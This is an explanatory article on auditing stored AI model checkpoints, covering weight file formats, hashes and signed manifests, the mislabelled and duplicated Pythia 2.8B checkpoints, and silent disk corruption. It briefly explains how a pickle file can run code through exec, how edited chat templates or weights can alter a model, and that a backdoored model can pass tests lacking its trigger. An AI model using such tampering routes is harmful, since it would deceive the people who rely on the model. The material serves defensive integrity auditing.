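# Detecting unrecorded defects and tampering in stored AI model checkpoints

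## What is stored, what can go wrong, and what an audit can show

A checkpoint is the saved state of an AI model at one point in training. It contains the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. It also contains the settings and helper files needed to load the model or continue training it. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they can resume after a crash, and they publish some of them for others to download. Over the years people copy, rename, convert and re-upload these files, and the contents can change by accident or on purpose. Auditing a stored checkpoint means using the files and any surviving records to establish whether the checkpoint is what it should be.

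### The files in a checkpoint

An artifact is any stored file that belongs to a model. The most important artifacts are the weight files, which hold tensors. These are named grids of numbers, and most layers of the network have at least one. Large models have too many tensors for one convenient file, so the software that saves them splits them across several files, called shards. According to Hugging Face's guide *Loading models*, the company's Transformers library splits any checkpoint above 50 GB and writes an index beside the shards. The index gives the total size of the weights (about 29 GB in the guide's example) and maps each tensor's name to the shard that holds it, such as `model-00006-of-00006.safetensors`. It contains no hashes, so an auditor can use it to detect a missing shard but not an altered one.

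A configuration file, usually `config.json`, holds the settings that determine the network's shape, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Some models also come with their own Python code for building the network. The same guide recommends loading such a model from a specific revision, because the code in the repository may change after the user has inspected it.

The tokenizer cuts text into small units, called tokens, and gives each one a number. The weights work only with the numbering used in training, so correct weights with the wrong tokenizer produce nonsense.

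A chat template turns a conversation into the one string of text that the model reads. It is a small program written in Jinja, a templating language with loops and conditions, and the Transformers library saves it as `chat_template.jinja`. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, the template should always match the format the model saw in training, and even extra whitespace can harm performance. A template can also look up the current date, so its output may change from one day to the next even if no file has changed. An attacker who edits the template can change what the model reads without changing the weights.

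These files are enough to run a model but not to continue training it. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, recommends also saving the state of the optimizer (the values that the training algorithm updates as it runs), the point that training had reached, and the latest loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Such a checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model alone. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* adds two items for resuming a run: the state of the scheduler, which sets the size of the training steps, and the state of the random-number generator. If the optimizer file is missing, the optimizer starts from scratch. The model still answers questions normally, so a user who only runs it would never notice that the file is missing.

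In practice, each checkpoint has its own folder, with a name such as `checkpoint-1000` for the state after 1,000 training steps. Forgather, a small open-source training tool, writes the weights, optimizer, scheduler, dataset position, random-number state and training progress to separate files in that folder. MosaicML's *Checkpointing* instead describes a single file that holds all of these, along with a timestamp and the name of the run. Either way, the progress data is further evidence of which step the weights come from, and an auditor can compare it with the folder's name.

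Training logs, the last kind of artifact, record values such as the loss at regular steps. The software can write them to disk next to the checkpoint or send them to a separate tracking service. A log on a separate service is more useful to an auditor because a fault or an intruder in the main storage does not reach it.

### What three file formats can carry

Weight files come mainly in three formats, which differ in what they can contain besides numbers.

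Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and PyTorch's standard save function uses it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function, and others call it with given arguments. The file cannot contain a new function, but it can call Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any program text passed to it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that holds one sentence of text, to which it adds an instruction that prints a message. When the file is loaded, the message appears and the original sentence comes back intact, so a user who checked only the loaded data would find nothing wrong. An auditor can list a pickle's instructions without running them, and an import of `exec` is visible in that list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that pickle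 files were still widely used, and still a security problem, in September 2025.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle for weights. As Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out, a file in this format has three parts:

1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header, *N*.
2. A header of *N* bytes, in plain text, that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions.
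3. The raw numbers.

The header may also contain free-form notes, but only as text, and the format has no place for code. The tensors must fill the data area without gaps, which leaves no room to hide a second file. The correct file length is therefore 8 + *N* + the end position of the last tensor. For example, if the header is 120 bytes long and the last tensor ends at position 4,096, the file must have 4,224 bytes, and a copy with 3,000 bytes is incomplete.

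An auditor can make a similar check on each tensor. In an example from Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, one tensor of the older language model GPT-2 has 768 values of 4 bytes each and occupies byte positions 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which matches 768 times 4. The auditor can read the header over the network without downloading the weights. The documentation states that the format does not check the values themselves, and a file full of meaningless numbers is valid if the sizes add up.

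A checkpoint folder can contain code even if its weights do not. In Forgather's layout, the weights are stored in safetensors format, but the optimizer, scheduler and other training files end in `.pt`, PyTorch's usual extension for files it saves with pickle.

GGUF, the format of the ggml software library for running models, is designed to put everything needed to load a model into one file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides for the weights, typed settings, the tokenizer and the chat template, and for optional fields that name the author, the source and any parent models. These optional fields help trace where a model came from, but whoever makes the file can write anything in them. A GGUF file contains no pickle-style Python instructions, but a chat template, if included, is a program. Many GGUF files also store quantized weights, which have lower precision than the original's.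 Quantization changes the bytes for a legitimate reason, so comparing the hashes of these files with the original's is useless.

### Defects and tampering

A defect is an unintended difference between what an artifact is and what it should be, whether in its bytes, label or behaviour. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to an artifact or to the records about it.

- A transfer breaks off and leaves a truncated shard, which is a defect.
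- A script saves the weights from step 1,000 in the folder for step 2,000. Every file is intact and the step label is wrong. This too is a defect.
- An intruder replaces one shard with the matching shard of another version of the same model. The tensor names and shapes are identical, so the swapped file loads without complaint. This is tampering.
- An intruder edits a few weights in place. The file keeps its name, its length and its header. This is also tampering, and it can be the hardest of the four to see.

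Tampering differs from a defect in intent, which cannot be determined from the stored bytes alone. An engineer can swap two files by mistake, and a faulty processor can change a weight. An investigator can establish that a difference exists by examining the files, but needs other evidence, such as the storage system's access logs, to decide whether someone intended it.

### Hash, manifest, signature and baseline

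A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a drastically different hash (Library of Congress, 2014). The Digital Preservation Coalition, which advises archives, considers the older MD5 algorithm sufficient for detecting accidental damage. Detecting deliberate changes requires a stronger algorithm such as SHA-256, because an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, because the hash is computed only from the file's contents.

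A manifest lists every file in a release with its hash. Archivists have long used manifests. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *File Fixity & Data Integrity* describes BagIt, a packaging format in which each folder of content comes with a list of file names and checksums (another word for such hashes). Because a manifest ties names to contents, it also exposes files that are missing, extra or swapped. But if a checkpoint's manifest lists only the files inside `checkpoint-2000` and not the folder's own name, checking against it won't detect a wrong step number in that name.

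Anyone who can alter a file can usually recompute its hash and update the manifest to match. Signing the manifest makes such changes detectable. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short value, the signature, from the manifest, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature fits both the manifest and the key. An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example in which software signs the folder of a small IBM language model. Verification succeeds at first but fails after `config.json` is deleted. Red Hat also explains that signing each file separately is not enough, because a user could combine correctly signed files from different releases into a model that nobody released.

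A signature proves that the holder of a key vouched for a particular manifest. Google, which helped develop the same signing software, says that signing gives users grounds for trust only if the training infrastructure was trustworthy and uncompromised.

The baseline is the earlier record or trusted copy against which an auditor compares a stored file. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a group of archives and libraries, treats this comparison as central to fixity checking, which means checking that files have stayed the same. The baseline can be a manifest or a second copy of the files. If the auditor has only a hash, they can tell that something has changed but not what. A second copy lets them see which bytes differ and, if that copy is intact, repair the file.

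Suppose a training run ends with four weights: 0.12, −0.40, 0.93 and 0.05. While the file is being saved, a fault flips the sign bit of the third weight, changing it to −0.93, and nobody notices. The developer then hashes the saved file, records the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest. Two years later, an auditor hashes the file, gets the same hash and confirms the signature. The match proves that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but the third weight is still wrong. If the developer later recovers a correct copy, it will fail the check because its hash will not match the one in the manifest.

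Digital audio has the same problem. A separate Library of Congress post (2014) describes how errors can enter a recording as the software first writes it to disk, before anyone has computed a fingerprint. The remedy is to take one fingerprint when the recording is created and another at the destination. The equivalent for a model is to hash the weights in memory before saving them. That would catch the flipped sign in the example, but not a fault during training.

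### Four questions an audit may ask

Much confusion about what an audit has established comes from running together four separate questions:

1. Are the bytes the same as those on record?
2. Is the record true?
3. Is the file well formed and free of unexpected code?
4. Does the model behave as claimed?

Comparing bytes gives the most definite answer, because the hash the auditor computes for each file either matches the baseline or does not. Reading every byte takes time with files of this size, but the auditor does not need to understand the model. The comparison detects truncated shards, swapped files and edited weights if the baseline was recorded before the change, but not a step label that was wrong from the start.

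Checking whether the record is true requires evidence from outside the record. An auditor can compare the folder's label with the step count inside the files, or compare the files with a log on another system. Hashes also help because they reveal duplicate files, as NDSA's *2017 Fixity Survey Report* points out. If the weights labeled step 1,000 and step 2,000 have the same hash, at least one label is almost certainly wrong, because ordinary training changes the weights between those steps. A signature identifies who stands behind the record but doesn't show that the record is true, since an honest signer can sign a mistake.

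The auditor checks whether a file is well formed with a static scan, which inspects the file's structure and contents without loading or running the model. The scan confirms that sizes and positions agree, that every tensor in the index is present, and that any pickle imports only what it should. The truncated shard fails this scan, while the swapped file and the edited weight pass. An unexpected import is not necessarily harmful. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which describes a scanning service by the security company JFrog, mentions that code inside model weights is not always malicious. The auditor therefore needs a list of permitted imports, or some other description of what is normal, and has to examine each exception.

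Behaviour is the only one of the four that involves running the model, and it is best tested after the scan, because loading a pickle can execute any code in it. The auditor gives the model test inputs and compares the results with published scores or with the loss in the training log. A badly damaged model will do visibly worse, but good results are evidence only about the inputs tried. A few edited weights may affect only inputs that the test does not include, and a model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, can pass any test that lacks the trigger.

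### Complete, partial and missing records

An auditor can answer more of these questions when more records have survived. Records are complete if there is a hash for every file, a reason to trust the list of hashes (a signature, or a copy held by someone else), a training log and a statement of how the model should perform. They are partial if some of this is missing, for instance if the developer hashed the final model but none of the intermediate checkpoints. They are absent if only the files remain, possibly renamed.

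| Question | Complete records | Partial records | No records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bytes as on record? | Yes, for every file | Only for files with a surviving hash | No |
| Is the record true? | Yes, as far as separate logs or copies can test it | Only where two surviving records cover the same fact | Only by comparing file and folder names with the data inside |
| Well formed, no unexpected code? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
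| Behaves as claimed? | Yes, for the inputs tested | Only for claims that survive | No, though the auditor can describe what the model does |

The auditor can always run the scan because it compares the file with the format's published specification, which does not depend on the file's history. Missing documentation only makes it harder to judge whether a piece of code is unexpected, since the auditor then has to go by what is usual for models of that kind.

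Partial records often list file names and sizes but no hashes. An auditor can still use the names to check whether all the expected files exist. The New York Public Library's guide *Fixity and Data Loss in Libraries* calls this a completeness check and recommends it as a quick survey of a whole collection after a disaster or a crime. It is much faster than hashing because the computer reads the directory without opening the files. If the sizes survive too, the auditor can also identify truncated files. Neither check detects an edited weight, because the edit changes neither the file's name nor its size.

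If no records exist for a file, a byte comparison is impossible because there is nothing to compare the file with. For such files, Orbis Cascade Alliance advises creating the missing fingerprints to establish trust from the present onward. A hash computed today will expose any later change, but damage already in the file becomes part of the new baseline.

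## The Pythia archive: duplicated checkpoints under different labels

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released so that others could study how a model changes during training. EleutherAI's project page, *Pythia*, describes 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. The names of the models trained on the reduced copy end in `-deduped`, and the others are the standard models.

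In each training step, a model processes a batch of about two million tokens, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights once. A full run takes 143,000 steps. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the model card (documentation page) for a small model added later, each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint has its own branch, a named version of the model's repository, such as `step3000`.

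Research on these files depends on every branch holding the weights from the step in its name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for example, looked for circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task, at each of the 154 checkpoints. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) subtracted the weights of each checkpoint from those of the next to see whether recent changes predict later ones. If two neighbouring checkpoints were copies of one file, the difference would be zero and there would be nothing to predict. Wang and colleagues used three smaller Pythia models, but anyone who had done the same with `pythia-2.8b`, the standard model with 2.8 billion weights, could have run into this problem.

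### Five generations of the 2.8B files

William Li found the extent of the fault while preparing to test whether EleutherAI had trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the right text. He needed an intact checkpoint to start from. EleutherAI had published the 2.8B pair five times under different names, and Li examined all five generations. He published his account, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, on 25 February 2026.

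| Generation | Repositories | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pythia-2.7b`, `pythia-2.7b-deduped` | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2 | `pythia-2.8b-v0`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0` | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
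| 4 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1` | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost matches the final deduplicated one | No duplication |
| 5 | `pythia-2.8b`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Single-file weights have the fault of generation 4; sharded weights are copies of the deduplicated model at the same step | No duplication |

The first two generations differ only in name, because EleutherAI renamed its models in January 2023. It later retrained the suite with more uniform settings and saved more checkpoints from early in training. The deduplicated models of generations 4 and 5 come from this retraining. Repositories with names beginning with `neox-ckpt` are in the format of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software.

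Generation 5, named `pythia-2.8b`, has the most complicated fault. A branch can contain the weights in three forms: one large safetensors file, one PyTorch file, and a set of safetensors shards. All three should hold the same numbers. But in the branch `step1000`, the two single files hold an almost fully trained model, and the shards hold the deduplicated model after 1,000 steps. Users get one or the other depending on which files their loading software picks, but neither is the standard model after 1,000 steps.

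A user who loaded the single files across the whole run would probably notice a problem, because the model at step 0 should be untrained but would already produce fluent text. The shards are more likely to mislead users because they produce a normal learning curve from a different model.

A file's size doesn't show whether its checkpoint is mislabeled. One commit page of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* lists the safetensors file as 5,684,693,096 bytes, but a correct checkpoint in the same layout would be the same size, because the size follows from the shapes of the tensors. A file list for the model also marks `model.safetensors` as "Safe". That label concerns harmful content, so a file with the wrong training step in its name can still receive it.

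Two other reports describe the duplication. In the title of issue 195 in EleutherAI's GitHub repository, dated 6 March 2026, a user reports that the 2.8B checkpoints are the same from step 0 to step 6,300. (EleutherAI's schedule has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the upper figure may be a slip.) Xun (2026) also reports the duplication in *Lagged Coupling*, a September 2026 paper on what can be read from a model's internal state during training. Xun had built a hash check into the study, which kept the 2.8B files out of the results. Xun presents Li's audit and the GitHub issue as later confirmation. But the paper came out after both, and Xun planned not to release the log that would date the discovery until the final version. Xun's account is therefore the only evidence for the order of events, though the order matters little to whether the files were faulty.

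### A hash check that needs no earlier record

Nobody had published the expected hashes for the 2.8B checkpoints. An auditor can still check that every checkpoint in the run has a different hash, since a repeated hash within a run points to a wrong label.

Xun used six sizes of Pythia and eight checkpoints of each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The software hashed the weights of all 48 checkpoints, and a size could enter the study only if its eight hashes all differed. When the 2.8B files failed, Xun set them aside, discarded the manifests that listed them and switched to a fixed version of the repository that had been checked. On the replacement files, Xun scored how well the model's own outputs separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2.8B model's score rose from 0.534 at step 1,000 to 0.968 at step 143,000. Eight copies of one checkpoint would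 have given eight equal scores, which a reader might have mistaken for a finding about the model.

An auditor can also run this check on a public host without downloading the weights, which for the 2.8B model would total about 875 GB across 154 branches in the safetensors format alone. The commit page for the model's safetensors file shows the file's SHA-256 hash and size, so the auditor can collect the hashes from those pages. Sorting the hashes puts any repeats next to each other.

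Some repeated hashes are legitimate. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the branch `main` corresponds exactly to `step143000`, so those two should match. An auditor has to list such aliases before treating a repeated hash as a defect.

The reverse case, in which files with different hashes hold the same weights, is harder to handle. Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the suite, compared `main` with `step143000` for the 70M deduplicated model. The hashes of the PyTorch files matched, but those of the safetensors files did not. A later conversion could explain this, since rewriting a file's header changes its hash but not its weights. A check that compares whole-file hashes would miss a duplicate converted this way. Hashing only the numbers, tensor by tensor in a fixed order, avoids the problem. It also lets an auditor compare weights across formats if both store them at the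 same precision. This method would have shown that the three sets of weights in a generation 5 branch disagree, again without any earlier record.

### Copies that pass the check

The sharded weights in generation 5 satisfy Xun's rule even though they belong to the wrong model. Each shard set is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. That model changed normally throughout the run, so the shards differ from step to step and every hash within the repository is distinct.

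The paper mentions these cloned shards when describing the incident, but cites Li for them. A rule that compares hashes only within one run could not have found them.

To catch them, the auditor has to pool the hashes of all the models, which makes 2,464 checkpoints for the 16 original models. A match between `pythia-2.8b` and `pythia-2.8b-deduped` at step 50,000 is then as visible as a match between two steps of one model. Such a match suggests an error because two runs on different text should not arrive at identical weights. At step 0, however, two runs can share the same initial weights, so the auditor needs to check the training settings before calling a match there an error. A match also doesn't show which of the two repositories is right. Li could tell from the pattern across the files, since the deduplicated repository was internally consistent and the standard one contained two incompatible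 sets of weights.

Even pooled hashes leave one of the five generations half explained. In generation 4 the standard checkpoints are all identical, which a hash comparison reveals at once. But they are only almost identical to the final deduplicated checkpoint, and a hash cannot show "almost": one changed bit gives an unrelated hash. Li found the resemblance with two measures of distance between models. He wrote out all the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, *a* for the first and *b* for the second, and computed:

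- **Cosine similarity**, the sum of the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. It is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
- **L2 distance**, the square root of the sum of the squared differences (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)². It is 0 only if every weight is equal.

For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, because the second is the first multiplied by two, but an L2 distance of 5.

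The generation 4 standard weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the final deduplicated checkpoint. In the older, intact generation, the final standard and deduplicated checkpoints had a similarity of about 0.43. Two separate runs are very unlikely to produce such similar weights, so the generation 4 standard weights probably derive from the deduplicated ones, though Li doesn't say how.

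However, no fixed threshold separates copies from independent runs, because two independently trained models can be just as similar early in training. In Li's figures for the older generation, the similarity between the standard and deduplicated models falls from 0.993 after 1,000 steps to 0.476 after 16,000 and 0.367 after 64,000. A similarity of 0.99 is normal at the start of a run but alarming at the end, so an auditor needs an intact pair from the same step for comparison.

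### Which text trained the "deduped" model

The second suspected defect concerns the model that passed all these checks. The deduplicated 2.8B checkpoints of generations 4 and 5 differ from step to step as they should, but the "deduped" label in their name may be wrong.

Li started from a report by researchers who had traced the origins of open models. He doesn't name them, but the description fits Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), who had reached that conclusion about this model in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their more general aim was to let a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from the developer's own. They relied on models' tendency to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on.

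The test works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of passages from the training data, with the position of each in the training order.
2. Measure how probable the model under test finds each passage.
3. Subtract the same measurement from an independent reference model, because some passages are easy for any model.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the results and the training positions.

Developers shuffle their data at random before training. A model trained independently of a particular shuffle should therefore correlate with it only by chance, so the probability of chance producing a correlation at least as large as the one observed can be calculated exactly. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and Kuditipudi and colleagues needed up to a million 64-token passages to detect them. As expected, in the 6.9B pair, the deduplicated model's scores correlated with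 the deduplicated training order, and the standard model's scores showed almost no correlation with it.

The deduplicated 2.8B model matched the order of the standard Pile. If the model had no connection with that order, the probability of a correlation at least this strong would be 10⁻⁶⁰ (the *p*-value). Kuditipudi and colleagues write that their results "strongly suggest" that EleutherAI trained the model on the standard data, contrary to its documentation.

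There was an earlier sign of the problem. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) measured how much Pythia models remember of particular batches, using every available size except 2.8B. An appendix explains that this size was left out because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the training order. The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) shows that the PyTorch weights were uploaded on 3 April 2023, so the label went without a public challenge of this kind for over a year, and no one named the likely error until 2025.

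The order test doesn't show how the error happened. EleutherAI may have pointed the training software at the wrong dataset, or it may have trained a standard model correctly and then uploaded it under the deduplicated name. The second possibility is worth considering because the retrained standard model is missing from the repositories where it should be.

### Li's partial retraining

Li also tested this question by taking the published step 0 checkpoint of the deduplicated model from generation 4, training it on each of the two datasets, and measuring which result came closer to the published weights. Starting from that checkpoint removed the random initial weights as a source of difference. A member of EleutherAI confirmed which software versions the original training had used.

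Li could not copy the hardware, because he had 8 or 16 graphics processors (GPUs) and EleutherAI had trained the 2.8B model on 64. Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 text sequences, which doesn't fit on so few GPUs at once. The software instead processes the batch in portions and adds up the results before it adjusts the weights, a method called gradient accumulation. The original run needed one portion per GPU, and Li's runs needed 8 to 32.

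| GPUs | Portions per step | Cosine, standard | Cosine, deduplicated | L2, standard | L2, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

In each row, the model trained on standard data ended up closer to the published "deduped" checkpoint. The cosine similarities differ only in the sixth decimal place, but the L2 distances show the difference more clearly. In the best run, the distance was about 10% smaller with the standard data. The same ordering appeared in two further pairs of runs, one on a different type of GPU and one with newer software, so it held in all five pairs.

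The table also shows that fewer portions brought the copy closer to the original. Li writes that he did not know why, and quotes an explanation from the AI model Claude. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum depends slightly on how the software groups the numbers. Different grouping gives slightly different weights after one step, and the differences build up over the following steps. The explanation is plausible, but Li's runs do not isolate the effect, because he also doubled the number of GPUs when he went from 16 portions to 8. When he used 8 portions on 8 GPUs of another type, the distances were 2.69 and 3.01, practically the same as with 16 portions. The number of GPUs may therefore account for part of the improvement he attributes to accumulation.

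Changes of GPU type, attention software and library version made little or no difference.

To test whether the method works on a correctly labelled model, Li repeated it with the 70M deduplicated model, whose training data nobody had questioned. The deduplicated data gave the closer match, and the gap widened as training went on. After 128 steps, the L2 distance was 3.89 for deduplicated data and 5.06 for standard data. After 1,000 steps, the distances were 113.34 and 121.67, with cosine similarities of 0.933 and 0.922. This is the opposite of the 2.8B result, as expected if only the 2.8B label is wrong.

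Li also compared the suspect model with the older generation at four points in training. Each time, the suspect model was closer to the older standard model than to the older deduplicated one, for instance 0.456 against 0.418 at the end. He calls this signal extremely noisy.

Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive" because he never reproduced a published checkpoint bit for bit. An exact match from standard data would have been conclusive, since training on other text would not produce the same weights. With only approximate matches, the conclusion depends on one distance being slightly smaller than another, and hardware affected the distances more than the dataset did. Going from 8 to 16 GPUs reduced the distance by 0.36, while the gap between the datasets was about 0.27. Li's tables for the 2.8B model also don't give the number of steps.

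In one of his side experiments with the 70M model, he tried three versions of the deduplicated data, each shuffled differently by the software. Two of them gave nearly the same distance after 128 steps, 3.89 and 3.93, although he had checked that they began with different text. The third gave 5.14, slightly worse than the 5.06 from the wrong dataset. So the distance depends on details of data preparation as well as on the dataset, and a small gap in favour of one dataset could in principle come from such a detail.

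The order test avoids these weaknesses because it requires no retraining and hardware-specific rounding does not affect it. The two methods use different evidence and agree, so it is very likely that the 2.8B "deduped" model was trained on the standard Pile.

This duplication deprives users of a comparison that the suite was built to offer. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) used the two 410M models to test whether removing duplicates from the training text changes how a model repeats itself. It found the same type of behaviour in both, with scores of 0.458 and 0.427 on its main measure. It treats this as weak evidence, partly because the deduplicated text is shorter and the model reads much of it twice. The same experiment at 2.8B with generation 5 would find no difference whatever the effect of deduplication, because the sharded files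 in the two repositories are the same model. The single files are a near copy of that model's final state.

### Step labels that count something else

Another problem with the first release of Pythia is that some checkpoint labels don't match the actual training step. EleutherAI's model card for that release, *Pythia-2.8B*, explains that three of the sizes (160M, 410M and 1.4B) used batches of about four million tokens instead of two million, so they needed only 71,500 steps to train on the same amount of text. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, then renamed these checkpoints to line up with the other sizes. In the first-release 1.4B model, `step1000` therefore comes from step 500.

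In both cases the model at `step1000` has seen 2,097,152,000 tokens, so the label correctly indicates how much text the model has read, but not how many times its weights were updated. A researcher studying how the learning rate changes from one update to the next, for example, would be off by a factor of two. An auditor who compares the folder name with the step count stored inside the checkpoint would raise a false alarm. The names are intentional, so the mismatch isn't a defect, but only someone who has read the model card can know that. The 2.8B model used the smaller batch from the start, so its first-release labels match its actual step counts.

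The retrained suite uses the two-million-token batch for all model sizes, which removes this problem. The change also means the same label on the same size of model can refer to different training steps in the two releases.

### What EleutherAI has repaired

Li added in a postscript that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. Whether it has finished fixing the 2.8B repositories is unconfirmed. Xun still described the generation 5 standard version as damaged in a September paper, but relied on Li's February audit.

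The old commit page gives a SHA-256 beginning `ab496f1c` for the safetensors file of `pythia-2.8b`. If the `main` branch still lists that hash, EleutherAI has not replaced the file. A new hash would show that the file has changed, but converting the same weights would also change the hash, so a user would still have to compare the new weights across steps and with the deduplicated model.

EleutherAI did correct a similar error in smaller models. According to the card for the 14M model, its address held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026, two days after Li's post. EleutherAI moved that model to `pythia-14m-deduped` and put a correctly trained standard model at the original address. According to Pythia Paths, it did the same for the 31M model. A copy of the card for the moved model, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, still states that no standard version exists.

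The correction changes how older work should be read. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), a study of how weights spread out during training, treated its 14M and 31M models as standard and its larger models as deduplicated, and noted that the two groups behaved similarly despite their different data. EleutherAI says the small models were deduplicated too.

Another study had trained nine extra versions of each of several Pythia models from different random starting points, to see how much the starting point matters, and used the original model as the tenth. For 14M and 31M, the nine new versions were trained on the standard Pile and the original on the deduplicated one, so differences between them could come from the training data as well as the starting point. Pythia Paths could establish this because the study's archived results recorded the exact commit of each model, and those commits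 are now in the history of the deduplicated repositories. If the results had recorded only the name `pythia-14m`, it would have led to the new, correct model, and the mix-up would not have been detectable.

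## Corruption from disks and faulty processors

The Pythia archive shows that intact files can carry the wrong label. Hardware can also damage the weights themselves. If a bit changes on disk after the developer hashes the file, the file no longer matches its hash, and an auditor can detect the change. But if a processor gets a number wrong during training, the error is already in the file when the developer hashes it, so the hash and any signature still match, as with the flipped sign in the earlier four-weight example.

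### How often disks corrupt data

In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (2008), Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues counted silent disk errors using logs from Network Appliance storage systems at hundreds of customer sites. The logs covered 1.53 million hard disks over 41 months, starting in January 2004. The systems store a checksum with each 4 KB block and recompute it whenever software reads the block. A mismatch means the data is wrong although the disk reported no error.

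The logs contained about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks. Among nearline disks, the cheaper class, 0.86% had at least one mismatch, compared with 0.065% of enterprise disks. Half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000, and the worst 1% of affected disks accounted for more than half of the total.

The errors also came in clusters. On nearline disks with two to ten bad blocks, more than half of those blocks were right next to another bad one. In one storage system, 92 disks developed mismatches, which suggests a fault in a shared part such as an adapter. Keeping two copies of a checkpoint in the same system is therefore less safe than it would seem from the figures for single disks.

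Sometimes a disk reports that it has written a block when it hasn't, or writes it in the wrong place. A block checksum misses this fault because the old block is still there with its old, matching checksum. The systems in the study caught some of these faults, on 365 disks, because they also recorded which file and position each block belonged to. In a checkpoint, such a fault could leave 4 KB of an older file in the middle of a tensor. A hash of the whole file exposes this only if the software computed it from memory before writing.

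These disks were in use between 2004 and 2007, so the percentages may not apply to current hardware. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ran a six-month study in the same period. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), it wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 MB permanently corrupted, a little over one byte in a billion. At that rate, the 875 GB of safetensors files for Pythia's 2.8B model would contain about 1 KB of bad data on average. If errors cluster as they did in the disk study, most archives of that size would have no bad data and a few would have much more than the average.

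### Scrubbing, parity and copies

A storage system detects a bad block only when something reads it, and an old checkpoint may go unread for years. Many systems therefore scrub their disks, meaning they regularly read every block to look for errors. In the 2008 study, the systems scrubbed each group of disks about every two weeks. Scrubbing found 49% of the mismatches on nearline disks and 73% of those on enterprise disks.

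The system needs redundant data to repair a bad block. Replication keeps complete copies on different machines. Google's file system, for example, gives each 64 KB block its own checksum and fetches the block from another copy if the checksum fails.

Erasure coding takes less space. The system stores a few extra blocks computed from the data, and can use them to rebuild blocks it has lost. The simplest version adds one parity block to a group. Each parity bit is 1 if the data bits in that position contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise:

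- Block A: 1011
- Block B: 0110
- Parity: 1101

If the disk with block B fails, the system applies the same rule to A and the parity and gets 0110 back. Codes with more parity blocks can survive more failures.

As Bairavasundaram and colleagues describe it, a scrub of such a group works as follows:

1. Read each block and check it against its checksum.
2. If a block fails, rebuild it from the other disks, after verifying their checksums too.
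3. If all blocks pass, recompute the parity from the data and compare it with the stored parity.
4. If the two differ, replace the stored parity with the recomputed one.

The last step can destroy the only means of recovering the data. Suppose the disk never wrote block B and still holds an older block, 0011, with a valid checksum. All blocks pass the first step. The system then computes a parity of 1000 from A and the old block, finds that it differs from the stored parity, 1101, and overwrites the stored value. Before the scrub, the system could have recovered the correct B from A and the stored parity. Afterward, the group is consistent but the correct B is lost. With a single parity block, the system can't identify which disk is wrong, but a second parity block would allow it to.

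Replication can spread errors in a similar way. If a file is already damaged when the system copies it, every copy has the same wrong bytes and a new checksum that matches them. Comparing the copies then confirms only that the copying worked. A backup job can also overwrite an older, intact backup with the damaged file. An archive can guard against this by checking the file against its manifest before each backup and keeping the previous version if the check fails.

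### Wrong numbers during training

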